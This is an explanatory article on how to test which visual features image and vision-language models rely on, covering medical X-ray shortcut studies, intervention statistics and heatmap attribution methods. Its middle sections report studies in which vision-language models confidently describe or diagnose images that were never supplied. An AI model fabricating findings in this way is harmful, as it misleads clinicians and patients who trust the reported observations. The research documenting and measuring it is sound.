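# Checking which visual features a perception model relies on, and what human inspection can and cannot assure

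## Perception models, shortcuts, and what it means to rely on a feature

A perception model is a neural network that turns images or video into labels, detections, measurements or text. Radiologists test such models on X-rays, and automated cars use them to find pedestrians and recognise traffic signs. Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on images not used in training, but a model can score well for a bad reason. For example, its output may depend on a hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray because the stamp happened to correlate with the diagnosis in the training data.

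Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the task and may fail elsewhere. A feature is any property of an image that a model's output can depend on, whether or not a person can see or name it. An older name for relying on shortcuts is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, cite classifiers that labelled a photograph "horse" because of a copyright tag in the corner, or "wolf" because of snow in the background.

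### From pixels to scores

The network receives an X-ray as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel. A greyscale image of 299 by 299 pixels has 89,401 of them. In a convolutional network, the most common design in the older medical work, the first layer slides small grids of weights across the image. At each position it multiplies the brightness values by the weights and adds up the products, so each grid gives a large result wherever a certain local pattern occurs, such as an edge at a certain angle. The layer then sets negative results to zero and often keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Later layers repeat the operation on the output of earlier ones and so respond to larger and more complex patterns.

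The last layer receives a list of internal values, h, and computes one score for each class k:

sₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

Here wₖ is a list of weights for that class and bₖ is a constant. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one: pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). The model predicts the class with the highest probability.

Training sets the weights. Developers show the network images with known labels and measure its error by a loss, typically the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11, and a probability of 0.2 costs about 1.61. An optimisation procedure then adjusts all the weights, in many small steps, to reduce the average loss over the n training images:

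(1/n) Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is an image and yᵢ its label. The formula contains no term for the reason behind a prediction. If a stamp goes with a diagnosis, weights that respond to the stamp lower the loss just as weights that respond to diseased tissue do. They often do so sooner. Delzer and Bender describe a "simplicity bias": where several cues predict the label, networks tend to prefer the ones that are easy to fit, such as background textures, colour casts and watermarks, over more complex features that bear on the task. Once an easy cue has brought the probability of the correct class close to one, the loss is close to zero and there is little left to push the weights towards anything harder.

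### A hospital tag on a hand X-ray

Radiologists estimate the maturity of a child's skeleton from a hand X-ray by looking at the finger joints, the wrist and the ends of the two forearm bones. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to do this with images from a 2017 Radiological Society of North America competition. They used 12,282 images for training, 1,425 for validation and 200 for testing, in five classes: infancy and toddler, pre-puberty, early and mid puberty, late puberty, and post-puberty.

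They then deliberately pasted a hospital tag with the letters "MGH" onto the training X-rays of the pre-puberty class, the second youngest of five, and left the other four classes untagged. The bones in the pre-puberty images still showed the evidence a radiologist would look for, but the tag alone was now enough to identify the class perfectly. Networks trained on these images came to depend on the tag. When the researchers added it to X-rays that such a network had placed in other classes, the network reclassified more than 85% of them as pre-puberty (a share they call the spurious score). In a clinic, such a network would probably classify a tagged X-ray of a sixteen-year-old as a young child's.

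Adebayo and colleagues built this faulty network to test whether explanation methods, such as heatmaps that mark the important parts of an image, would reveal the fault to someone who did not know about it. A planted fault suits this test because the right answer is known. It is also simpler than most real faults because it is a single visible object that correlates perfectly with one class.

### Why held-out images do not expose a shortcut

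Suppose a developer sets aside a random tenth of the tagged collection for testing. The pre-puberty X-rays in the test set also carry the tag, so a network that relies only on the tag classifies all of them correctly. Accuracy on held-out images estimates accuracy on further images from the same source. A network that identifies pre-puberty X-rays by the bones and one that uses the tag can agree on every image from that source, in which case no test on such images, however large, can distinguish them. Delzer and Bender add that developers use held-out images to choose between versions of a model, so the shortcut influences which version they keep.

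Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, illustrate how much a model's score can depend on where its images came from. They pooled chest X-rays from two hospital systems, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai in New York. Pneumonia was far more common in one than in the other. They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen image with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Ranking each X-ray only by its hospital's average rate of pneumonia reached 0.861. The network they trained on the pooled images reached 0.931 on held-out images from the pool, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images taken separately, and 0.815 at a third system in Indiana. Telling the hospitals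 apart helps only when their images are mixed, which would explain why the pooled score is higher than the score for either system alone. The drop in performance at new hospitals was statistically significant in three of the five comparisons.

### Reliance, and three things it is confused with

A model relies on a feature if changing that feature, with the rest of the image held fixed, changes its output. This definition is based on experiment because a score cannot show what a network depends on. Let x be a hand X-ray and x′ the same X-ray with the tag pasted in. The model f relies on the tag, for that image, if f(x′) differs from f(x). A deliberate change like this is called an intervention. It may change the output scores without changing the predicted class, and it may have an effect on some images but not others, so a useful statement about reliance also gives the size of the effect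 and how often it occurs.

A feature can be present in an image without the model relying on it. If every X-ray in all five classes carried the same tag, the tag would be visible but would not help distinguish the classes, so training would not favor predictions that depend on it.

A feature that correlates with the label is more suspicious, but the correlation is a property of the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that image sharpness and contrast were enough to distinguish positive from negative cases in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 chest X-rays, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This is a concern for anyone training on COVIDx, but it doesn't show whether a particular network uses sharpness. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review of large pretrained models,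 makes the same distinction.

The hardest case to distinguish from reliance is a feature that the network encodes but does not use. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to test whether a network's internal values contain information such as which hospital an image came from. Suppose the tag shifts the internal values h by an amount a along some direction d. The score of class k then changes by a(wₖ · d). If that change is the same for every class, the softmax cancels it and the probabilities stay the same. A probe could then detect the tag even though the prediction does not depend on it. The 2026 review therefore advises researchers to manipulate the suspected factor while preserving the clinical content, and check whether the predictions change. An encoded feature still calls for care even if the current prediction does not use it. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents a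 software framework for finding shortcuts in medical images, warns that a shortcut inside a pretrained model can spread to the many later tasks that developers build on it.

### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

In 2020 a number of groups published networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with very high scores. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt networks of this type and tested them on images from other hospitals (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). Because images of the new disease were scarce, developers had taken their positive cases from one source and their negative cases from another. DeGrave and colleagues did the same. Their negatives were 112,120 X-rays from a single US hospital, and their positives came from an online repository of 408 X-rays gathered from journal figures and websites. Any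 consistent difference between the two sources, in lettering, cropping or the patient's posture, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

DeGrave and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from these sources and 0.76 on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain. Guessing scores 0.5, so the networks lost nearly half of their advantage over chance. The researchers expected Valencia to make a better training set because its positive and negative cases came from the same region. Networks trained there scored 0.995 on held-out Valencia images but 0.70 on the American and online ones. The negatives had come from one hospital and the positives from several, in a different period, and these differences seem to have been enough to cause the drop.

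A drop in performance at a new hospital does not by itself prove that a model relies on a shortcut, since the new hospital may define the disease differently. The Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. DeGrave and colleagues therefore retrained the model, counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained (0.973 against 0.74). It also remained when they used simpler networks.

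The direct evidence came from altering the images. X-rays carry a small marker that shows which side is left or right, and its style differed between the sources. When the researchers swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about one half. For the positive image it fell only to about 99%, so the network still classified it as positive. Pasting in a marker also changes the pixels under it, so as a control the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, which almost never had so large an effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where they tended to lie in positive images, also raised the estimated probability.

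DeGrave and colleagues also warned that testing on images from another hospital can fail to reveal a shortcut. Even on the other data source, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam through the body with an AUC of about 0.95 or more. If men make up more of the cases in both places, a network that relies on sex will do well in both. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of disease. The exact share is uncertain, because they did not measure how much of the performance that remained on the other data source was due to cues such as sex and beam direction.

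Little harm seems to have followed. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science department, that clinical use of these models was probably "rare or nonexistent", although several hospitals had installed one of them for unclear purposes. Better results were possible with better data. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) presents a network trained on images from one clinical site. Its AUC there was 0.82, well below 0.992, but it stayed between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside collections.

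*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) warns that modern pretrained image encoders do not solve shortcut learning. It describes a classifier that was over-confident on patients with a chest drain and under-confident on patients without one. Doctors insert such a drain to treat a collapsed lung after diagnosing it, so the patients who most need the classifier are those without a drain. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, report a related bias in photoacoustic imaging, which makes pictures of tissue from the sound it gives off under pulses of light. The cue in this case is the trace that each device leaves in its images.

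### What a safety check has to establish

To show that a model is faulty, an investigator needs only one feature and some images where changing that feature wrongly changes the output. A safety check must instead show that harmful reliance is absent throughout the operating domain (the conditions for which the makers intend the system) or stays within a stated bound. For the bone-age network, such a bound might be that adding or removing a hospital tag changes the predicted class in fewer than one X-ray in a thousand.

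Deciding whether a shortcut is "harmful" takes judgement. DeGrave gave the example of a network that infers from an X-ray that a patient is elderly and therefore raises the odds of COVID-19. The association may be real, but a physician who thinks the result is based on the condition of the lungs could be misled. Engineers of automated cars have a formal procedure for such judgements, which Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) apply to perception networks in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*. They rate each hazard by how severe the injury would be, how often the situation arises, and whether a driver could still take control. One of their safety goals is reliable detection of objects in "diverse and previously unseen driving scenarios", which no collection of test images can cover completely.

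A model may rely on a feature even if a test on a sample of images finds no effect. If an investigator adds the tag to 200 X-rays and no prediction changes, the tag could still change as many as about 1.5% of predictions, at 95% confidence. That figure holds only if the 200 are a random sample of the operating domain, and it applies only to this tag, so a new scanner or style of tag requires a new test.

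The list of features to test is also open-ended. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a trained network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays, with no hint that it relies on a hospital tag. She could expose the fault within minutes by pasting a tag into an X-ray, but only if she already suspected the tag.

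## Stating what a model may rely on and measuring it by changing the image

The claim that a model "looks at the right things" is too vague for an experiment to refute. To test it, a developer has to specify which features the model may use and which it must not, the operating domain, the largest tolerable effect, and how much confidence the test should provide.

For the bone-age network, the permitted features are the bones that radiologists examine. The forbidden features include the hospital tag, the left-or-right marker and the scanner's brightness settings. The operating domain might be hand X-rays of patients under nineteen at three named hospitals. The limit for the tag would then require 95% confidence that changing it alters fewer than one prediction in a thousand on these X-rays.

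For some features, it is hard to decide whether a model may rely on them. Girls' skeletons mature earlier than boys', so a network that infers a patient's sex from the X-ray may be more accurate as a result. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which removing spurious features lowered accuracy, more for some groups than for others.

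Besides listing forbidden features, the developer needs to state which features the model must respond to, because a network that predicted "late puberty" for every X-ray would never respond to a tag. For example, the developer could claim that replacing the hand with one from another age class, while keeping the tag and the background, changes the prediction in at least a stated share of cases.

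### The spurious score

Adebayo and colleagues measure reliance on a forbidden feature with the spurious score. Let f(x) be the class that the network predicts for an X-ray x, let T(x) be the same X-ray with the tag pasted in, and let j be the class that carried the tag in training. The score is the probability

P( f(T(x)) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

The condition after the bar leaves out X-rays that the network already assigns to class j, because adding the tag could not change their prediction to j.

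Suppose an investigator pastes the tag into 400 untagged X-rays that the network does not classify as pre-puberty. If the network then classifies 352 of them as pre-puberty, the score is 352/400 = 0.88. The standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 400), or about 0.016, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.85 to 0.91.

Adebayo and colleagues called a network "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 on every signal they had planted. These cut-offs gave them clearly faulty and clearly sound networks to compare, but would make poor safety limits, since a tag could still make a network that scored 0.09 reclassify nine X-rays in a hundred. The score also counts only switches to one class. An investigator who cares about other errors should record switches to any class, changes in the probabilities, and the effect of removing a tag already in the image.

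Like the marker swaps in the COVID-19 study, this edit needs a control. The control is a neutral patch of the same size, pasted into the same place in the same 400 X-rays. If the patch changes 8 predictions to pre-puberty, covering the pixels explains very little of the 0.88. If it changes 300, the network responds to almost any rectangle in that corner. A patch with different letters would show whether the effect is specific to this hospital's tag or occurs with any lettering.

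### How many clean trials a claim of absence needs

Now suppose none of the 400 X-rays switches. If the true rate of switching is p, the chance of seeing no switch in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n. For 400 trials that is 0.75%, or one X-ray in 133. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials with no switches, or about 4,750 with one.

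These figures assume that the X-rays are independent, and ten images of the same child provide little more information than one. They are also averages over the operating domain. If late-puberty patients make up 5% of it, a sample of 3,000 contains about 150 of them, and the bound for that group alone is looser, at 2%.

Testing many features requires even more trials. With twenty forbidden features and a separate 95% bound for each, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 64% if the errors are independent. Keeping the overall risk at 5% requires 99.75% confidence for each feature, which takes about 6,000 clean trials per feature. The same 6,000 X-rays can be reused for all twenty features, with a different edit for each.

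### Changing objects and backgrounds

Removing an object is harder than adding one because something has to fill the space it leaves. A hospital tag usually lies over the empty margin of an X-ray, so a patch of plain background can replace it. A chest drain crosses the lung, and an editor who erases it has to invent the lung tissue behind it. If the prediction then changes, the cause may be the missing drain or the invented tissue.

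Swapping backgrounds has similar problems. A cow cut out of a meadow and placed on a beach has a cut edge and the wrong lighting, and cows on beaches are rare in any training set. A drop in accuracy could come from any of these.

Moayeri and colleagues left the content in place and added random noise to either the object or the background. They used about 26,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and hired workers to outline the object in each. They then compared a model's accuracy with noise on the object, a_fg, and with noise on the background, a_bg. Their measure, relative foreground sensitivity, is

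RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

where ā is the mean of the two accuracies. The denominator is the largest gap that is possible at that mean, so the result lies between −1 and 1, and a positive value means that noise on the object does more damage. A model with accuracies of 90% and 70% has an RFS of 0.5. Another with 60% and 40% has the same gap but an RFS of 0.2, because its mean leaves room for a much larger one.

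The researchers ran ten random trials at each of seven noise levels on roughly 5,000 test images, or about 350,000 trials per type of model. Noise on the object did more damage on average, but for ships and birds, noise on the background often did more. The lowest scores came from convolutional networks that had undergone adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to being easily misled. Networks that had learned by matching related images, or images with captions, also scored lower than those with standard training. All the models classified more than 90% of the clean test images correctly, so these differences were hard to detect from ordinary accuracy.

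Adding equal noise to every pixel puts more total noise in larger regions, which could exaggerate the importance of large backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues repeated the analysis with the total noise equalised and obtained similar results. Noise in the background may also disrupt the model's processing of the whole image, including the object. This confound is harder to rule out, and it would lower accuracy even if the model had drawn no useful information from the background.

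### Shape against texture

In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. They showed people and networks images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as the outline of a boat with the texture of a chair. People mostly classified the images by shape, while the networks mostly classified them by texture.

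*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies three flaws in the experiment. The "texture" in the hybrids also carried colour and pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, so there was more of it than of the shape. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. The paper also objects to the forced choice, because a network may follow texture when two cues conflict because the texture stands out more in the image, yet classify ordinary photographs well without it.

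They therefore suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt the overall outline and a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. They tested twelve networks and twenty people on 800 photographs in 16 categories, showing the people each image for a fifth of a second. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained for the people and four of the networks.

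| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| MobileNetV3 | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced but only 28% after the fine shuffling. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape. Modern training more than doubled the 28% without changing the architecture, so this dependence is not a fixed property of convolutional networks. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, came closest to the human results.

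The comparison between texture and shape is less even than it looks in the table. By the researchers' measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, while the fine shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Part of the gap between 80% and 28% may therefore exist because the filter removed less of the texture than the shuffling removed of the shape. Shuffling also creates block edges that natural photographs don't contain, and modern training often includes cut-up or partly masked images, which could prepare a network for this test. The study gives good reason to doubt a general bias towards texture, but it does not rank the cues exactly.

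The ranking also changes with the task. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on medical and on satellite images. The medical networks' performance generally fell most when colour was removed, except on chest X-rays, which have no colour. The satellite networks relied more on texture than the others did. Results from photographs of cats and boats are therefore weak evidence about a network that reads hand X-rays.

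### Taking the whole image away

The crudest test is to remove the image. For the bone-age network, this would reveal only which class it gives by default. The test is more useful for vision-language models, which take an image and text and reply in text, because they still receive the question without the image.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them without any image to versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. One question asked whether a chest X-ray showed abnormal findings, and another asked for the number on a licence plate. GPT-5 also judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The researchers counted responses that did neither as "mirages".

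On average, the models confidently described absent images more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models. GPT-5 produced a complete radiology report with normal findings. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, and it reported diseases more often than normal findings. The researchers falsely stated in these prompts that an image was attached, so the test resembles a failed upload more than a user forgetting the image.

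#### Accuracy without images

Asadi and colleagues then ran four of the models on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The range across individual benchmarks was 60 to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

This ratio doesn't account for guessing. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions that the researchers describe as having four options each, GPT-5.1 answered 76% of questions correctly with images and 48% (829 of 1,730) without them, a ratio of 63%. If we subtract 25 percentage points from both scores, the amount expected from random guessing, the ratio falls to 45%. The problem is worse for VQA-RAD, a set of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, where a model that scored 80% with images would keep more than 60% of that score by guessing at random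 without them.

The researchers also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. Their counts from a later step do not fit this. On the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 335 of 1,042 questions (32%) without images. It scored 68.8% with them, a gain of about 37 points.

Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that cannot process images, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions it outperformed all the general-purpose models they compared, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that many of the questions can be answered from their wording alone. The comparison doesn't show who reads X-rays better, because the radiologists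 had not practised on 100,000 questions of the same pattern.

High accuracy without an image also does not prove that a model ignores the image when it has one. Asadi and colleagues say they are not claiming that models never use images, and Asadi told Live Science that models are "very good at interpreting images" (*AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*).

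*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, sorts each model's answers to 2,579 questions into four groups: right both with and without the image, right only with it, right only without it, and wrong both times. The change in accuracy from adding the images is the second share minus the third, so it can be small even when many answers changed from wrong to right and many others from right to wrong. Some models were less accurate overall with the images than without them.

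#### Cleaning the benchmarks

Asadi and colleagues proposed a remedy called B-Clean. Each model first answers the benchmark questions without images. The researchers then delete every question that at least one model answered correctly and compare the models, with images, on the rest. For three models and three benchmarks, this removed between 74% and 77% of the questions and changed the ranking of the models on two of the benchmarks.

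Much of that removal could be due to chance. If three models guess independently, at least one is right 49% of the time with five options and 58% with four. A benchmark that required the images would therefore still lose about half of its questions. The remaining questions are also unusual, because every model answered them wrongly from the text alone. On the cleaned MicroVQA, the models scored between 15 and 23% with the images present, where random choice among five options gives 20%. Asadi and colleagues say the cleaned scores allow only a relative comparison of the models included.

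*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) describes another method, in which designers train a text-only model on some of a benchmark's questions and test it on the others to find questions with a learnable pattern. On a benchmark of spatial questions built from templates, using this method to help remove questions lowered a trained model's score without images from 44.7 to 32.0. On MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, removing the questions the method flagged worked no better than removing questions at random. Models seem to answer those questions from general knowledge, not from a pattern in the benchmark that the method could find.

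*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection by proposing that mirages have two causes. Sometimes a model answers from the text alone, and sometimes it forms internal activity like that produced by a real image. Cleaning the questions could reduce only the text-based kind. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers labelled a response as a mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image. A response would get the same label if the model guessed correctly from the text and then confirmed the guess from the image. The paper leaves a causal test of its hypothesis to future work.

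Benchmarks differ greatly in how much they depend on images. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) presents one on which accuracy falls by 34 to 61 percentage points when the image is missing. *OpenMedReason* (2026) reports a blank-image test meant to confirm that its medical questions cannot be solved from text. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 72% to 55%, so it kept 76% of its original accuracy, and GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept similar shares. Scores for perception within the models' written reasoning fell much further, by 48 to 76%. The models' dependence on the image was therefore much clearer when their reasoning was graded as well as their final answers.

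### Newer models and different wording

Later studies found large differences between models. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) sent 11,700 requests for a diagnosis to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, again with a false statement that an image was attached. Most prompts also gave the patient's age, sex and race. Overall, the models invented a diagnosis in 18% of cases, according to a summary from Vohra's university (Sapio, 2026, *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*). Gemini rarely did so, while GPT-5.4 did so for every combination of patient and image type.

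Claude declined most requests, but it returned melanoma in 94 of 100 responses to a 65-year-old white man who asked about a "skin mole". When Vohra changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion", Claude declined all 100 requests. Someone who tested only "lesion" would have missed the fault. In 62 of the 94 melanoma responses, the written explanation mentioned the missing image, but the separate diagnosis field still named a disease. A reviewer who read only the explanations would have counted those 62 as refusals.

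Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, gave 14 models the right image, a wrong image of the same kind, a wrong image of another kind, or a black one. They report mirage rates between 57.3 and 75.0% under ordinary prompts. These rates are shares of all inputs, and a quarter of the inputs had the right image, so 75% is the maximum. Counting only the unsuitable images, the rate was 76% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 97% for GPT-5.4. When the prompt asked the model to classify the image first, these two rates fell to 15% and 24%, but several weaker models improved much less. The figures for ordinary prompts may be too high, because the judge looked only for expressions of uncertainty and so could have counted a response that plainly described the wrong image as a mirage.

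Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, corrected this by giving the judge a caption of the image that the model had received. They also traced the fault to training. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer, and let H(A | Q) be the lowest average loss that a model can reach from the question alone. The best model that ignores images then does worse than the best model that uses them by

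H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

which is the information that the image adds to the question. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" half the time and the image always settles it, the difference is 0.69. If the answer is "yes" 99% of the time, it is 0.06, and training gives the model little reason to use the image. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the loss never penalises a confident answer to one.

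Ahmed and colleagues added such cases to the training data, with a refusal as the correct response. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the share of unsuitable images that led to a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Blank images stopped causing mirages. Most of the remaining mirages came from wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. In four runs on one model, the training also made the model decline to answer for 3.5–25% of valid images.

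### Features nobody thought to change

In every experiment in this section, a person first chooses what to change. Adebayo and colleagues called a network "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background, so a network could depend on the scanner's contrast setting and still count as normal.

Combinations of features make the list longer. A network might respond to the tag only on images from one scanner, and twenty suspect features form 190 pairs. Software agents can choose and run many more interventions than a person can, and formal proofs can cover every input in a defined set, but an investigator who can make only a fixed number of edits still needs some hint about which ones to try.

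## How heatmaps assign importance to parts of an image

A heatmap colours each part of an image by an estimate of how much that part contributed to a model's output. A bright patch in the corner of a hand X-ray, for example, would give an investigator a reason to look for a tag there. An attribution method is a procedure that computes a heatmap from a model and an image. The main methods define "contributed" differently, which alone can make their heatmaps of the same prediction differ.

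### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, measured how sensitive a class score is to each pixel. Let S(x) be the score of the chosen class before the softmax. The importance of pixel i is

Mᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

which is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel's brightness changes slightly. For a colour image they took the largest of the values for the three colour channels. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the values for all pixels at once.

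A heatmap depends on which model output it is computed for. A class's probability rises when its own score rises or when other classes' scores fall, so a map for the probability of pre-puberty mixes evidence for pre-puberty with evidence against the other four classes.

A gradient describes only how the output responds to very small changes in the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although setting x to 0 would remove the whole output. For the same reason, a gradient map could miss a hospital tag that the model relies on. Gradient maps also tend to be noisy. A variant called SmoothGrad averages the maps of many copies of the image with random noise added, and the amount of noise is another setting to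 choose.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues avoided the flat regions by adding up gradients along a path. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and blends it gradually into the real one. The importance of pixel i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice, software averages the gradient over evenly spaced points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough, so a map takes 20 to 300 times as much computation as a plain gradient. The values add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. If the computed values do not add up to roughly this total, the developer needs more points.

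The choice of baseline can change the heatmap greatly. The first factor in the formula is zero for any pixel that equals the baseline, so that pixel gets zero importance however the network uses it. With a black baseline, the heatmap for a tag made of white letters on a black margin could highlight only the letters. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended black for object recognition, but Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, call a baseline of zeros "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or average image. However, a blurred baseline tends to give smooth regions little importance, because blurring hardly changes them.

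### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, computed importance at a layer inside the network, usually the last convolutional one. Such a layer consists of channels, and each channel k is a coarse grid of values Aᵏ that shows where in the image a certain pattern occurs. The method gives each channel a weight, adds up the weighted grids, and keeps only the positive values:

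αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Here Z is the number of positions in the grid, so αₖ is the channel's average gradient. Software then stretches L to the size of the image. The computation takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

The last convolutional grid in VGG, an older network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, is 14 × 14. Each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, so a small tag might appear only as a warm-colored corner. Earlier layers often have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from those layers distinguish classes less well.

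Averaging the gradients can also hide a channel that affects the score. If a channel's gradient is +1 across the left half of the grid and −1 across the right half, the average is zero, so the channel gets no weight and disappears from the map. A variant called HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying gradients and channel values cell by cell.

Keeping only positive values removes evidence against the chosen class. For a network with a single yes-or-no output, the standard map therefore shows only the support for "yes". *Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the gradient of the output's absolute value, so that the map covers support for either answer. The paper also points out that a map shows only location. If a network responds to something in the hair region of a photograph, the map does not show whether the network uses colour, shape or texture.

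### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share again, until it reaches the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed this basic rule:

Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

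Unit k divides its share of the importance, Rₖ, among the units in the layer below in proportion to aᵢwᵢₖ, where aᵢ is the activity of unit i and wᵢₖ is the weight between the two units. If two units feed 3 and 1 into a unit whose share is 8, they receive 6 and 2. The shares add up to the same total in every layer, and computing a heatmap takes about as much computation as a plain gradient.

The rule becomes unstable when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. With inputs of 3 and −2.9, the denominator is 0.1, so the inputs receive 30 and −29 times the unit's own relevance. A common remedy is to add a small constant to the denominator. Researchers also combine several rules in one network. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for example, describes one rule for the final layer and another for the convolutional layers.

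These choices matter because many different maps have the same total, as Bach and colleagues acknowledged. Sundararajan and colleagues built two small networks that receive different LRP values even though they give the same output for every input, so no edit to an image could tell them apart. At one input where both networks output 1, the basic rule, with constant terms left out, assigns 1.5 and −0.5 to the two inputs of one network and 2 and −1 to those of the other. Sarpong and Commey treat the problem as dependent on the rule and the architecture.

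### Covering and removing parts

Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls:

Oₚ = f(x) − f(x with patch p covered)

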